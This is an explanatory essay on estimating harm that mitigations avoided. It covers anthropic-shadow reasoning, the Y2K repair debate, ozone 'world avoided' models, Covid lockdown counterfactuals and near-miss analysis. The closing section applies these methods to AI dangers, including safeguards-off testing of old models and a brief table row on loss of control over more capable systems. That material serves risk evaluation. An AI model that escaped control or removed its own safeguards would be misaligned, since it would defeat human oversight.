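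The assumption that chance decided who had protection matters more than the width of the range. Organisations usually protect themselves because they have reason to worry, or because they are careful about everything. If 96% of the protected organisations escaped harm, as before, and the mitigation never causes harm, the probability of necessity depends on how many of them would have escaped without protection. It is 37.5% if they were the more exposed organisations and only 60% would have escaped, and about 6% if they were the careful ones and 90% would have escaped. The records of who had protection and who suffered harm would look the same in both cases. Tian and Pearl show that, without some knowledge of how organisations came to be protected, such records put no limit on the probability.

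Tian and Pearl also give an example in which two sets of figures, each misleading alone, together show whether a painkiller caused the deaths of patients who took it. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 of every 1,000 without it, so the drug looks almost harmless. Outside the trial, where patients choose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users die and 28 of 1,000 non-users, so the drug seems to protect people. But the trial implies that if none of those 2,000 patients took the drug, 28 would die. Since 28 non-users did die, none of the users would have died without the drug, and it killed both of those who did. Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers, and real data will seldom give such a clear answer, but the same method can be applied to preventive measures whenever an investigator has both a trial and a record of what people chose.

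All of this requires a comparison with a group that faced the same danger without the mitigation, or failing that, with a simulated one. When a danger threatens everybody at once, there may be neither, and if it is severe enough, nobody would survive to record what happened.

### Dangers that would leave no observers

No one will ever find evidence in the Earth's rocks that an asteroid wiped out all life, because no one would be left to look. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued that people who rely on the historical record therefore systematically underestimate how often such catastrophes happen. They describe the histories that nobody could survive to observe as lying in an "anthropic shadow". If they are right, humanity's survival so far is weak evidence of safety.

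Their main example, which Thomas reconstructs, concerns supervolcanoes. Suppose each period has a one-in-two chance of an eruption, and life has a one-in-ten chance of surviving each eruption. Life mostly dies out in worlds with many eruptions, so the worlds that still have inhabitants are mostly those that had few. Eruptions appear in only about 1 in 11 periods of their records, so the true rate is 5.5 times the recorded rate.

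The arithmetic is correct, but it starts from a known rate and works out what survivors will find in the record. Survivors have the opposite problem of inferring the rate from the record. To see the difference, take a million dangerous planets with that eruption rate and a million calm ones where the chance of an eruption is 1 in 11 per period. The chance of surviving an eruption is one in ten on both. The numbers to expect after 11 periods are roughly as follows:

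| | Dangerous planets | Calm planets |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Still inhabited | 1,400 | 391,000 |
| Still inhabited, with exactly one past eruption | 540 | 38,600 |

A geologist on one of these planets finds a single eruption in the record. Among inhabited planets, 39% of the dangerous ones show exactly one eruption, compared with 10% of the calm ones. The shadow argument relies on this difference. But a calm planet is about 280 times as likely to be inhabited as a dangerous one, so the combined odds are about 70 to 1 that hers is calm. She would get the same odds if eruptions were harmless, so she can take the record at face value.

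Thomas's central objection is that long survival is itself evidence that the danger is rare, and that this evidence cancels the bias from looking only at survivors. Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth and whose existence never depended on its volcanoes. The Martian can obviously treat the Earth's long survival as evidence. A human who knows the same facts about the Earth has the same evidence about eruptions, even though only the Martian could have observed that life on Earth had ended.

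*Against Anthropic Shadow*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a game of Russian roulette to argue that people can learn from their own survival. Defenders of the shadow may deny this because humans were bound to find themselves alive. In the game, one gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and lives. If survival taught him nothing, he should be equally happy to use either gun in a second round. But players who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while players who switch survive both about once in 1,000. In the comments, Jonas Moss at first defended the shadow and denied that the player learns anything. The example led him to withdraw his arguments, although he remained uncomfortable with reasoning as if one could have observed one's own non-existence.

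The objection may not hold if the universe differs from the one in the table, where dangerous and calm planets exist side by side. Suppose instead that it contains a vast number of planets, either all dangerous or all calm, and the geologist doesn't know which. Somebody will be alive in either case. If she thinks of herself as a random pick from all the observers alive at the same stage of their planet's history, she should compare only the 39% with the 10%, and the single eruption is then evidence for the dangerous universe. *Against Anthropic Shadow* concedes this, but objects that the choice of comparison group is arbitrary and that other choices give other answers. Thomas also expects disagreement over one step, the principle that people should match their beliefs to known chances without first asking how many observers each outcome would produce. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*,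 accepts the shadow and estimates that in most plausible cases it shortens the Earth's expected habitable future by a factor of ten to a hundred, which would still leave millions of years.

The critics' argument is stronger for natural catastrophes, where the record is long. Homo sapiens has existed for about 200,000 years. Using a model by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, Thomas notes that this record supports a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 100 million about a million times more strongly than a risk of 1 in 14,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had worried that the risk estimate was biased, since a species may need a long, safe past before it can study its own history. Thomas replies that a long, safe past is good evidence of low risk, regardless of why a species needs one.

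*The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* (2025) applies the idea of missing observers to neglect. One civilisation watches for asteroids and deflects them, while another does nothing. As long as no asteroid comes, the second civilisation considers its policy a success, and if one does come, nobody survives to recognise the mistake. A poll of surviving civilisations would indeed find no failures, but the neglectful civilisation's safe record is poor evidence for its policy mainly because impacts are rare. If the yearly chance of an impact were one in 1,000, it would have a 90% chance of getting through a century unharmed, and an outside observer would learn no more from that century than the inhabitants do.

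A few safe years are weak evidence that a new technology is safe. If someone thinks the technology is equally likely to carry a 1% yearly risk of ending humanity or no such risk, five years of survival should lower their belief in the risk only from 50% to 49%.

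## Comparing the protected with the unprotected: the Year 2000 computer problem

An unprotected comparison is a place, group, period or system that faced the same danger without the mitigation. The Year 2000 computer problem (Y2K, or the millennium bug) seems to offer many. Computers everywhere reached 1 January 2000 within about a day of one another, and some countries and firms had prepared for years while others had hardly begun.

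The problem began in the 1960s, when programmers stored data on 80-column punched cards and saved space by writing years with two digits. They kept doing this after the cards fell out of use. A program that reads 00 as 1900 may put records in the wrong order, reject a valid credit card as expired or miscalculate somebody's age. Martyn Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, describes a 104-year-old American who was invited to join a class of four-year-olds in 1992 because her birth year was recorded as "88".

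Programmers could repair a system by storing all four digits of the year or, more cheaply, by adding a rule that 00 to 19 meant 2000 to 2019. Finding every place that needed the repair was the hard part. People worried most about embedded systems, the small computers inside lifts, pumps and power-station equipment, because there were billions of them and nobody knew which ones used dates. Heathrow Airport told Thomas, who led Y2K work at the consultancy Deloitte & Touche, that it would have to close if its lifts failed.

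Predictions varied widely. In *Year 2000 Recession?*, the economist Edward Yardeni (1998) told readers to "prepare for the worst", and a fringe expected the end of civilisation. By late 1999 officials were calmer. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), funded by the World Bank under United Nations auspices, had predicted few if any serious disruptions. But many people still expected trouble wherever preparation had been slow, and in November 1999 a British body, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year.

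Nobody knows exactly what the repairs cost. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, gathers several estimates. John Koskinen, who coordinated the American effort, gave another in the Office of International Information Programs' interview *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000). He estimated the worldwide cost by doubling the Commerce Department's figure for the United States, because he thought the country had spent about half the world's total.

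| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Management and Budget | US federal government | $8.34 billion |
| Commerce Department | US government and business | About $100 billion |
| International Data Corporation, a market research firm | United States | $134 billion |
| Gartner Group, a consultancy | United States | $150–225 billion |
| Koskinen | World | $200 billion |
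| International Data Corporation | World | $320 billion |
| A Newsweek journalist | World | $500 billion |

Hundreds of things went wrong after midnight, nearly all of them small. About 800 slot machines shut down in Delaware, and a chocolate shop in New York lost its cash registers for three hours. The Pentagon lost its satellite intelligence for two and a half hours because of a botched repair. *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2001) reports figures given at a conference of Y2K managers later that month, according to which 80% of failures had been insignificant, 16% had briefly interrupted a service and 4% had interrupted one significantly.

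### Quiggin's case

The Australian economist John Quiggin had argued in the press in 1999 that the bug might never bite. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, concluded that most of the money had been wasted. He thought that most organisations should have chosen "fix on failure", or repair only after a breakdown. His argument runs as follows:

1. Software has always had faults, and organisations are used to working around them. Where a failure would be intolerable, engineers already build in independent backups or make the machine fail safely, as when the gates at a level crossing drop if the power goes off.
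2. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country confined its repairs to critical systems. Eastern Europe and most poorer countries did almost nothing. None of them suffered serious failures.
3. Small firms and schools that were not ready reopened in January with few problems, if any.
4. Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, because many programs handle future dates and many financial years begin early. Nobody reported the failure of a critical system that year, even though some organisations were poorly prepared. The best forecast for 2000 was therefore also zero, even without further repairs.

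Quiggin made an exception for a few "mission-critical" systems that must respond continuously, such as an aircraft's navigation computer. He also thought that the evidence early in 1999 was good enough to justify the cheaper policy.

The second and third points matter because people had predicted the opposite. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Declares Y2K Rollover a Success* (2000) reports that on 2 January Koskinen was still warning of minor disruptions when small businesses reopened, and that he said most of the firms at risk had five employees or fewer. Nearly all of those firms avoided even minor disruptions.

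The fourth point is the most interesting as a method because anyone could have used it before the deadline. Early failures can help predict later ones, but a count of zero has a margin of error. If the expected number of critical failures in 1999 had been three, there was still a 5% chance of seeing none. Gartner's ratio of 65 to 35 would then give five or six in 2000, far fewer than the alarming forecasts implied.

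The calculation also assumes that the two years were alike, but a chip that only reads today's date should not fail before the rollover, and Gartner's own chart showed embedded failures peaking then. In addition, most companies had aimed to finish their repairs by December 1998, according to Martyn Thomas, so the quiet of 1999 partly reflects systems that had already been repaired. Quiggin can answer that unprepared organisations had a quiet year too, but the strength of that answer depends on whether they were a fair comparison.

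His argument about leap years was weaker. Programs had often mishandled them, and he inferred from the lack of publicity that the resulting errors were too minor to report. Thomas quotes a Cooperation Center bulletin about an aluminium plant whose control system could not handle the 366th day of 1996. The whole system shut down, which damaged equipment and delayed production for a long time. A sister plant running the same software heard about the failure in time to switch to manual control, so fix on failure cost it much less.

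### Repairs that spread

Defenders of the spending reply that the unprepared benefited from other people's work. According to an article in The Conversation, suppliers distributed corrected software worldwide, so it also reached people who had made no preparations. This is spillover, protection that passes from those who applied a mitigation to those who didn't. Because of it, the unprepared can avoid harm even when the mitigation was needed, just as an unvaccinated child can escape measles in a vaccinated class.

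There is good evidence that some spillover occurred. In 1996 repairs to business software cost $1 to $2 per line of code, and people expected the price to exceed $4 by 1998. According to the Cooperation Center, it instead fell to a few pennies because programmers developed tools that found and corrected dates automatically. Knowledge also spread. Engineers spent about a year testing lifts and found no problem, Koskinen told the Office of International Information Programs, so anyone who started later could leave lifts alone.

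In Italy the protection may have been more direct. When the government's coordinator began checking with key utilities, they told him the work was already done. Umpleby concluded that multinational companies had been helping their Italian suppliers and that nobody had thought to tell the government. This would explain a good deal, but the account is second-hand and comes from a conference of people who had worked on the repairs.

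Quiggin replied that spillover does not fit the official story, in which somebody had to check vast numbers of individual devices. This is only partly right. A country can't borrow the checking itself, but it can learn from others which devices don't need to be checked. He also said that if Italy did well by waiting for others, perhaps Australia should have waited too. That may have been good advice for Australia alone, but it could not have worked for every country, since someone had to build the tools and test the lifts.

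### How much the unprepared depended on computers

Koskinen also argued that less prepared countries were less exposed to the problem, because many of their power and telephone systems still used analogue controls, which had no dates. Quiggin accepted this for very poor countries but called it absurd for Italy, where computers were widespread. He added that, under the standard account, less advanced countries should have had the worst trouble, because they relied more on old mainframes (the large central computers of banks and governments) and on programs from the 1970s and 1980s.

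Spending figures suggest that Italy did some work on the problem. Martyn Thomas reproduces the Cooperation Center's comparison of spending per telephone line, which uses lines as a rough substitute for the number of computer systems. In 1999 the United States spent about $195 per line and Italy $97. Guenier, who ran Taskforce 2000, the body that had warned travellers away from Italy, also insisted in *Y2K aftermath* (2000) that large Italian and Spanish companies had not ignored the problem.

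But those figures cover only 1999, when the Americans had already been working on the problem for years. International Data Corporation, which supplied them, put total American spending at $134 billion, or about $780 per line. If Italy had spent almost nothing before 1999, the real gap was closer to eight to one than two to one. Italy's later spending also bought more, since the price of repairs had collapsed. Italy therefore spent much less than the United States, but how much protection it got is unknown.

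### Failures that nobody reported

A company that repairs a fault quickly has no reason to announce it. Quiggin himself quotes the final report of the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which Koskinen chaired. According to the report, surveys taken before the rollover found that over 70% of companies had already experienced Y2K glitches, and the public had heard about virtually none of them.

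Governments were no more forthcoming. The Senate Special Committee found that 32 countries, including Australia, Britain and Germany, had reported no incidents to the Cooperation Center's website, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. The committee's own list, which it could not verify item by item, includes a court in Bari that accidentally erased its data for 1999 and problems in 20 small Italian town governments. It also includes malfunctions at more than 15% of small businesses in France. If that figure is roughly correct, Quiggin's estimate of "few, if any" problems at small firms is too low for France.

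The hidden failures show that the fault was real and common, but not that repairing it in advance was worthwhile. Quiggin used them to support his own case, arguing that if most companies had run into the bug and repaired it before anybody noticed, they had already tried fix on failure and it had worked. The President's Council came close to conceding this when it said that most Y2K problems could be fixed without inconveniencing people.

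Fix on failure, however, works only if someone notices the failure, and some errors stay hidden from the people who would have to repair them. Nine British hospitals used a program that had worked correctly for ten years but began miscalculating pregnant women's dates of birth in January 2000. It gave more than 150 women wrong results in screening for Down's syndrome, and some women at high risk were told that they needed no further tests. According to Martyn Thomas, the fault was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of affected babies.

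### Tests of unrepaired systems

The most direct evidence about an unrepaired system comes from setting its clock forward. Chrysler did this at an assembly plant in 1997. The security system locked everybody in or out, and the time clocks that determined people's pay stopped working. Such a test compares a system with itself, so the result doesn't depend on whether two countries, such as Italy and America, are alike.

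The results depended heavily on what counted as a failure. Thomas cites a British government brochure from February 1998, which put the share of embedded systems that failed compliance tests at about 5%, rising to between 50% and 80% for the more sophisticated ones. The Senate Special Committee reports that analysts in late 1998 and early 1999 projected a failure rate of 2–3%, but that tests in the last quarter of 1999 pointed to 0.001%. The British figure of 5% is 5,000 times that rate.

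The two rates probably measure different things. A device can fail a compliance test by printing the wrong year and still do its job. The Cooperation Center complained that people too rarely asked "So what?" when they heard that a system was not ready, because a "failure" in electricity or telephone equipment often meant only that managers lacked some information. The food company Kraft tested 832 controllers on its production lines and found that about 83 used dates, and about three of those had a fault. Kraft nevertheless treated every controller as critical, because it would have to destroy any food that might have been cooked incorrectly.

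The reported figures for large administrative systems were far worse. Koskinen told the Office of International Information Programs that Los Angeles County had gone through thousands of systems and estimated that about 60% would have stopped, leaving the county unable to pay staff or benefits. The county had some reason to prefer a high number because it had just paid for the repairs, and an estimate is weaker evidence than a demonstration like Chrysler's. But the estimate would have to be many times too high for the danger to have been trivial.

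### What makes a comparison fair

A small trial at the engine maker Pratt & Whitney shows how comparing repaired programs with unrepaired ones can mislead. CFO's *Testing the Code* reported that the company tested 400 programs, some repaired and some not. It found that 3% of the repaired programs needed another change, while the unrepaired ones had no errors. The company had left those programs alone because they contained no date calculations, so the difference does not show that repair causes faults.

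An unprotected comparison is fair under three conditions, whether it concerns Italian computers or open-weight AI models:

- **Equal exposure.** Both groups faced the same danger to the same degree. Pratt & Whitney's programs did not.
- **No spillover.** The mitigation did not also protect the group that went without it.
- **Equal reporting.** Harm in either group was equally likely to come to light.

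Quiggin's comparisons each have trouble with at least two of them:

| Comparison | Equal exposure | No spillover | Equal reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy and the United States | Doubtful, since Italy relied somewhat less on computers | Failed: Italy got cheap tools, tested knowledge and probably direct help | Doubtful, since many governments left out known incidents |
| Small firms and large organisations | Failed: small firms had simpler systems and could write invoices by hand | Failed: suppliers gave away corrected software | Failed: nobody could monitor 23 million small American firms |
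| 1999 and 2000 | Partly failed: some chips could fail only at the rollover | Failed: many repairs were complete before 1999 | Doubtful, since companies hid their glitches in 1999 |

All these defects bias the comparisons towards Quiggin's conclusion, because each could make an unprotected group look safer than it was. They do not refute him, since a very large danger should still have caused some conspicuous disasters among thousands of badly prepared organisations, and unequal reporting can hide a wrong invoice much more easily than a failed power grid. The comparisons are therefore good evidence against the catastrophic forecasts but poor evidence about moderate harm.

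The Senate Special Committee's list contains a better comparison than any of these. Many shops processed card payments with CyberCash's software, and the company offered a free upgrade before the deadline. Some shops never installed it, and their customers found duplicate charges on their cards. The comparison is good because the shops used the same product for the same purpose, one shop's upgrade did not protect another, and customers everywhere check their bills. It shows that the fault was real and that, without the upgrade, it caused annoying but reversible harm. There was still some spillover, because a shop that had waited could end the trouble by installing an upgrade that already existed. Its experience is therefore weak evidence of how long the duplicate charges would have continued if CyberCash had waited too.

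### Different systems, different verdicts

"Was Y2K real?" has no single answer, because the evidence differs so much between kinds of system:

| Kind of system | If nobody had ever repaired it | If people had repaired it only after it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Large financial and payroll systems | Many would probably have stopped or produced wrong figures | Probably serious disruption, of unknown length |
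| Embedded chips | Very few would have failed | Little harm in most places, with costly exceptions in some factories |
| Small firms' software | Wrong bills and inaccessible accounts | Usually some hours or days of working by hand |
| Software with unnoticed errors, as in the hospitals | Continuing harm | Harm until somebody noticed |

Most of the remaining disagreement concerns the large financial systems. Koskinen said banks could not have done the work at the last minute, and that federal agencies that started in 1995 were still working on it in mid-1999. But they were searching all their code, and repairing only what had broken would have been quicker. Nobody measured how much quicker, or how well programmers would have coped if thousands of organisations had needed them in the same week.

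Quiggin's exception also seems to have widened. In 2005 it covered systems that must respond continuously, which he explicitly distinguished from programs that run at intervals, such as most payroll programs. Twenty-five years after the rollover, in comments beneath his essay *Y2K*, he agreed that repair had been a success for large organisations with mission-critical systems that needed correct dates. He still objected, convincingly, that officials had wanted microwave ovens checked and that small firms had paid for help they did not need.

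The two sides also used different baselines. Koskinen said that "the world as we knew it would end" if nobody had done anything more after early 1998. Quiggin compared the actual effort with prompt repair after each breakdown. Both could be right, because a fault that would eventually have stopped every payroll may still take only an afternoon to correct. An individual country could also start late and use other countries' tools, which was probably the cheapest option as long as enough other countries started early.

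Whether the spending was justified also depends on when people made each decision. The embedded chips turned out to be nearly harmless, but people learned this by testing them, so the result does not show that the testing was foolish. Replacing harmless chips after the results were known is harder to defend. Guenier conceded that companies had perhaps spent too much, but knew of no major organisation that had cut back its project as it learned more. Fear of lawsuits, however, gave organisations a reason to continue regardless. Even if Quiggin is right that the evidence was sufficient by early 1999, it came too late to save most of the money. By International Data Corporation's estimates, the United States had by then spent about $100 billion of its $134 billion total.

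## Reconstructing the harm that was avoided: models and near misses

The ozone layer offers no unprotected comparison. The chemicals that destroy ozone spread around the whole planet, so a country that kept producing them would have had the same sky overhead as a country that stopped. In such a case scientists can sometimes build the missing comparison in a computer:

1. They write a model of how the danger causes harm and run it with the mitigation that people actually applied.
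2. They compare the results with what happened.
3. If the two agree, they take the mitigation out of the model, leave the rest as it was, and run it again.
4. The difference between the two runs is their estimate of the harm avoided.

Atmospheric scientists call the run without the mitigation the "world avoided".

Agreement with the past is not enough to make such a result believable. A programmer could write a model in which a herd of elephants wants to enter New York and garlic repels every one of them. The model would match the record perfectly, since the city has no elephants, and deleting the garlic would fill the streets. A reconstruction deserves more trust than this if it meets four conditions:

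- Researchers have tested how the danger causes harm independently of the event in dispute, for example in a laboratory.
- Some of the harm occurred before the mitigation took effect, and somebody measured it.
- The model made predictions that could have turned out wrong.
- The run without the mitigation includes what people would realistically have done instead.

### The ozone layer

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation, which causes sunburn and skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage this ozone. CFCs break down at high altitude and release chlorine, which destroys ozone in a repeating cycle of reactions. Public alarm led to a ban on CFCs in spray cans by the late 1970s, but other uses were pushing production up again by 1980. In 1985 scientists reported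 a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that limited production of CFCs and similar chemicals.

Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world that had never regulated ozone-depleting chemicals. Their model combined the chemistry of the upper atmosphere with its temperatures and winds, because losing ozone cools the air and changes how it circulates, which affects further ozone loss. They assumed that production of the chemicals grew by 3% a year from 1974. The simulated world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics held steady until about 2053, then fell almost to zero within five years. By 2060, summer levels of the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern middle latitudes.

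The assumed growth rate of 3% a year is not high. CFC production had grown by 12–17% a year before 1974, as Newman, Oman and colleagues (2008) pointed out in an earlier version of the article. They also ran the scenario in a second, simpler model with different physics and chemistry, and the results agreed well. But at 3% a year, production would reach about fifteen times its 1974 level by 2065, and the model cannot show whether people would have let production grow that much.

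The baseline is also more extreme than a world without the treaty. Newman and colleagues assumed that nobody had given an early warning, so their simulation removes Molina and Rowland's discovery and the spray-can bans along with the Protocol. The 67% measures what the world gained from finding out about the danger and acting on it, and only part of that gain came from the treaty. People would probably have reacted eventually anyway. Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, thought it quite unlikely that emissions would have kept growing at such rates until mid-century as evidence of the damage mounted.

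Chipperfield and colleagues asked what the Montreal Protocol had already achieved. They ran a detailed chemical model twice with the actual weather from 1979 to 2013. One run used the measured amounts of ozone-destroying chemicals. The other was identical until 1987, after which production grew by 3% a year and roughly doubled by 2013. Assuming this growth is much less speculative than assuming a fifteenfold increase.

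The run with the real chemicals closely matched satellite measurements. In the run without the treaty, the Antarctic hole was about 40% larger by 2013, and ozone loss over the northern middle latitudes had more than doubled, to about 15%. Sunburning radiation in 2011 was 8–12% higher in the most populated parts of Australia and New Zealand and over 14% higher in Britain. Both runs used the same weather, so the model left out how ozone loss changes temperatures and winds. Chipperfield and colleagues expected this to make their estimate for Antarctica slightly too low.

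Their most striking result concerns the Arctic in the unusually cold winter of 2010–11. That March, the ozone overhead fell to a minimum of about 230 Dobson units, the standard measure, just above the threshold of 220 below which scientists speak of an ozone hole. Without the treaty, it would have fallen below 120, and the hole would have covered nearly 20 million square kilometres, about as much as the Antarctic holes of the 1990s.

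### Why the ozone case is strong

Measured damage showed that the danger to the ozone layer was real. Ozone fell while chlorine was rising, and scientists found the Antarctic hole two years before the Montreal Protocol. They then explained that the hole formed there because clouds in the extremely cold polar stratosphere allow chlorine to destroy ozone much faster.

The ozone hole surprised scientists, and today's models are convincing partly because of what people learned from the damage. If governments had banned every use of CFCs in 1975, the hole might never have appeared. A later reconstruction would then have relied mainly on laboratory chemistry and might well have left out the effect of polar stratospheric clouds.

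Ground measurements provide a further test, though they are weaker evidence than they seem. *Success of Montreal Protocol Demonstrated by Comparing High-Quality UV Measurements* (McKenzie, Bernhard and colleagues, 2019) compared UV readings from 17 sites, from Greenland to the South Pole, with the output of two models. Without the treaty, UV levels in the middle latitudes should have risen by about 20% since the early 1990s. Instead, the daily maximum at clean-air sites stayed roughly constant for about twenty years, as the models predicted for a world that complied with the treaty.

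If UV had kept rising while chlorine fell, that would have meant either that something else was destroying the ozone or that the models were badly wrong. But someone who believed that CFCs were harmless would also have predicted steady UV, so the readings don't show which view was right. Records from before the treaty would have helped, but McKenzie and colleagues note that nobody has high-quality UV measurements from before the early 1990s. They could only calculate from ozone data that UV had probably increased in the 1980s.

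Recovery is better evidence, because there would be no reason to expect it if the alarm had been false. If chlorine destroyed the ozone, the ozone should return in a particular pattern as chlorine declines. In *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025) looked for that pattern in how Antarctic ozone had changed in each month and at each height, and separated the effect of declining chemicals from those of greenhouse gases and natural variation. According to *Detection and attribution in stratospheric ozone recovery*, a summary of the research, the decline in the chemicals explains most of the observed pattern, and natural variation alone is unlikely to have produced it, with 95% confidence.

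The size of the ozone hole in a single year could not have shown whether the treaty worked, because it also depends on the weather. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, at about 27 million square kilometres, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). The cause was an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica. Paul Newman, who led the 2009 study, estimated that the 2026 hole would have been 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres larger if the ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak.

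There is therefore little doubt that CFCs were dangerous or that cutting them prevented serious damage. The estimate for 2013 is also fairly secure. The figure of 67% for 2065 is much less secure because it depends on nine decades of hypothetical human decisions.

### Covid-19 and the behaviour of frightened people

Human decisions matter even more in an epidemic, where people can change their behaviour within days. In June 2020, Seth Flaxman and colleagues estimated in *Nature* that government measures had averted about three million deaths in 11 European countries by early May. They used recorded deaths to infer how many people had been infected some weeks earlier. They then estimated how many others each infected person had infected, and how far that number fell when governments closed schools, banned public events or ordered a lockdown. To calculate the deaths averted, they ran the model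 without any of the measures, with the virus still spreading at its original rate.

Much of this reconstruction has a solid basis. Nobody seriously doubts that the virus spreads through contact between people, and there were plenty of deaths to measure. The weak point is the baseline. As hospitals filled, many people would have stayed at home without being told to. A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose infections have reached 9,000 a week when a government imposes a lockdown, after which they halve every week:

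| What happens next | New infections over four weeks | Infections the lockdown avoided, on this baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Lockdown, and infections halve every week | 8,400 | |
| No lockdown, but worried people stay at home and infections hold steady | 36,000 | 27,600 |
| No lockdown, nobody changes their behaviour, and infections triple every week | 1,080,000 | 1,071,600 |

The two estimates of the lockdown's benefit rely on the same record of actual infections, but one is nearly forty times the other because their baselines differ. Flaxman and colleagues acknowledged in their article that the scenario without measures was illustrative and would overestimate deaths, because people would have changed their behaviour anyway. The three million is thus an estimate of what would have happened if neither governments nor individuals had reacted. It is too high as an estimate of what government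 orders achieved, but the article does not show by how much.

A separate dispute concerned which measure was responsible. Flaxman and colleagues had concluded that lockdowns had a large effect and the other measures a much smaller one. Later in 2020, Kristian Soltesz and colleagues reran the original code and replied in Nature that the data could not support such a ranking. Governments had introduced several measures within days of one another, and the delay between infection and death varies from person to person. The death curve therefore bends gradually and does not show which measure caused the change.

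Where the data were inconclusive, the model's results depended on its assumptions. The model allowed the rate of spread to change only on the dates when governments introduced measures. If people gradually became more careful over two weeks in March, the model had to attribute the effect of their caution to one of those dates. Sweden never had a lockdown, but its epidemic slowed too. The model attributed most of that slowdown to a ban on public events, although it estimated that such bans had very little effect elsewhere.

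Soltesz and colleagues accepted that the measures as a whole had reduced the spread of the virus, so their criticism is no reason to think that the danger was exaggerated. The criticism does matter to a government choosing between closing schools and closing everything in the next epidemic, because the model could not reliably estimate the effect of each.

### Near misses

Modeling an avoided harm requires a well-understood mechanism. For rare events without one, investigators can start from a near miss, an event that came close to the feared harm. One near miss was the Arctic winter of 2010–11, when ozone came within about ten Dobson units of the threshold for an ozone hole.

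Gordon Woo, an expert on catastrophe risk, developed a method for learning from near misses. A downward counterfactual is a way a past event could have turned out worse, and an upward counterfactual is a way it could have turned out better. Woo recommends that people who manage the risk of earthquakes or terrorist attacks work out the downward counterfactuals of past events. If past outcomes were lucky, a record of only what happened can make a danger look small.

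Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy (2020), in *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory*, proposed applying the idea to AI. They sort recorded AI incidents by whether someone caused the harm deliberately and whether the problem arose before or after release, then group similar incidents. For each group, they try within a time limit to think of a plausible version in which somebody dies. They discard the groups for which they cannot think of one and develop the rest into short scenarios that can guide regulation. They kept 8 of their 15 groups.

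One of the incidents they recorded was a fraud in which a criminal cloned a chief executive's voice and obtained about $243,000. They dropped the group it belonged to because they found no plausible lethal version, but a criminal could have used the same cloned voice to phone the manager of a chemical plant and tell him to ignore an alarm. They also dropped a group that included inaccurate medical diagnoses by AI, although a missed tumour can kill. The results of the procedure therefore depend heavily on who imagines the lethal versions and how much time they have.

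The larger weakness is that someone can always tell a worse story, and a story without probabilities does not show how close the disaster was. For the chemical plant, three things would have had to go differently:

| Step | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| The criminal wants to cause deaths and not to steal money | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| The manager obeys a telephone call | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
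| No other safety system stops the accident | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
| All three | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 40 |

The story is the same in both columns, but one result is 2,500 times the other. Aliman and colleagues do not assign such probabilities. They warn that their method cannot predict the future, and they present it as a way to prepare. It is reasonable for that purpose because it can find weaknesses that somebody should examine, but it is not evidence that a past danger was serious. An analyst who looks only for worse versions of events will also make every event look more alarming than it was, because better versions were possible too.

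A near miss is much more informative when only one barrier prevented the harm and someone has measured how often that barrier fails. With the two independent filters described earlier, about one request gets through for every nine that the second filter blocks, so the company can use its log of near misses to estimate the harm and then check that estimate.

### Which AI dangers could be reconstructed

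AI has one advantage over the atmosphere and epidemics. A developer that keeps an old version of a model can switch off its safeguards and run the real thing again, with no need to simulate it. This is a safeguards-off test, and it can establish what the model would have done when asked. It cannot establish who would have asked, or what they would have done with the answer. The dangers in this table run from the easiest to reconstruct to the hardest:

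| Danger | What investigators can run again | Partial damage to measure | What they would still have to guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins through software flaws | The attack, on an isolated copy of the unrepaired software | Many earlier break-ins | Whether attackers would have found the flaw before its repair |
| Fraud with cloned voices and faked video | The deception, on volunteers | Many reported frauds | How many criminals would have used older methods instead |
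| Manipulation of elections | The effect of a message on volunteers' opinions | Known campaigns, but rarely a measured effect on votes | Whether the effect would have lasted and changed the result |
| Biological weapons | Some steps of the work, with harmless substitutes | Very little | Whether a capable person would have tried and succeeded |
| Loss of control over systems far more capable than today's | Tests of existing systems only | Small incidents, including some in 2026 | How the more capable systems would have behaved |

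Avoided harm is easiest to reconstruct for computer break-ins, because a copy of the software behaves the same way as the original. An investigator can show that an attack works on the old version and fails on the repaired one. Attacks on similar flaws are also common enough to give some idea of how soon criminals would have used this one. Fraud is nearly as easy to reconstruct, because it happens often and victims have a reason to report it. However, volunteers who know they are in an experiment may be harder to fool than a busy employee.

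Elections are harder because there are few of them and each has many causes. A model that divided the credit for a result among hundreds of influences would face the same difficulty as the attempt to separate the effects of school closures from those of lockdowns. Tests may establish fairly well how much an AI model helps with biological weapons. But attempts are so rare that estimates of how often someone would have tried could differ as widely as the guesses about the chemical plant.

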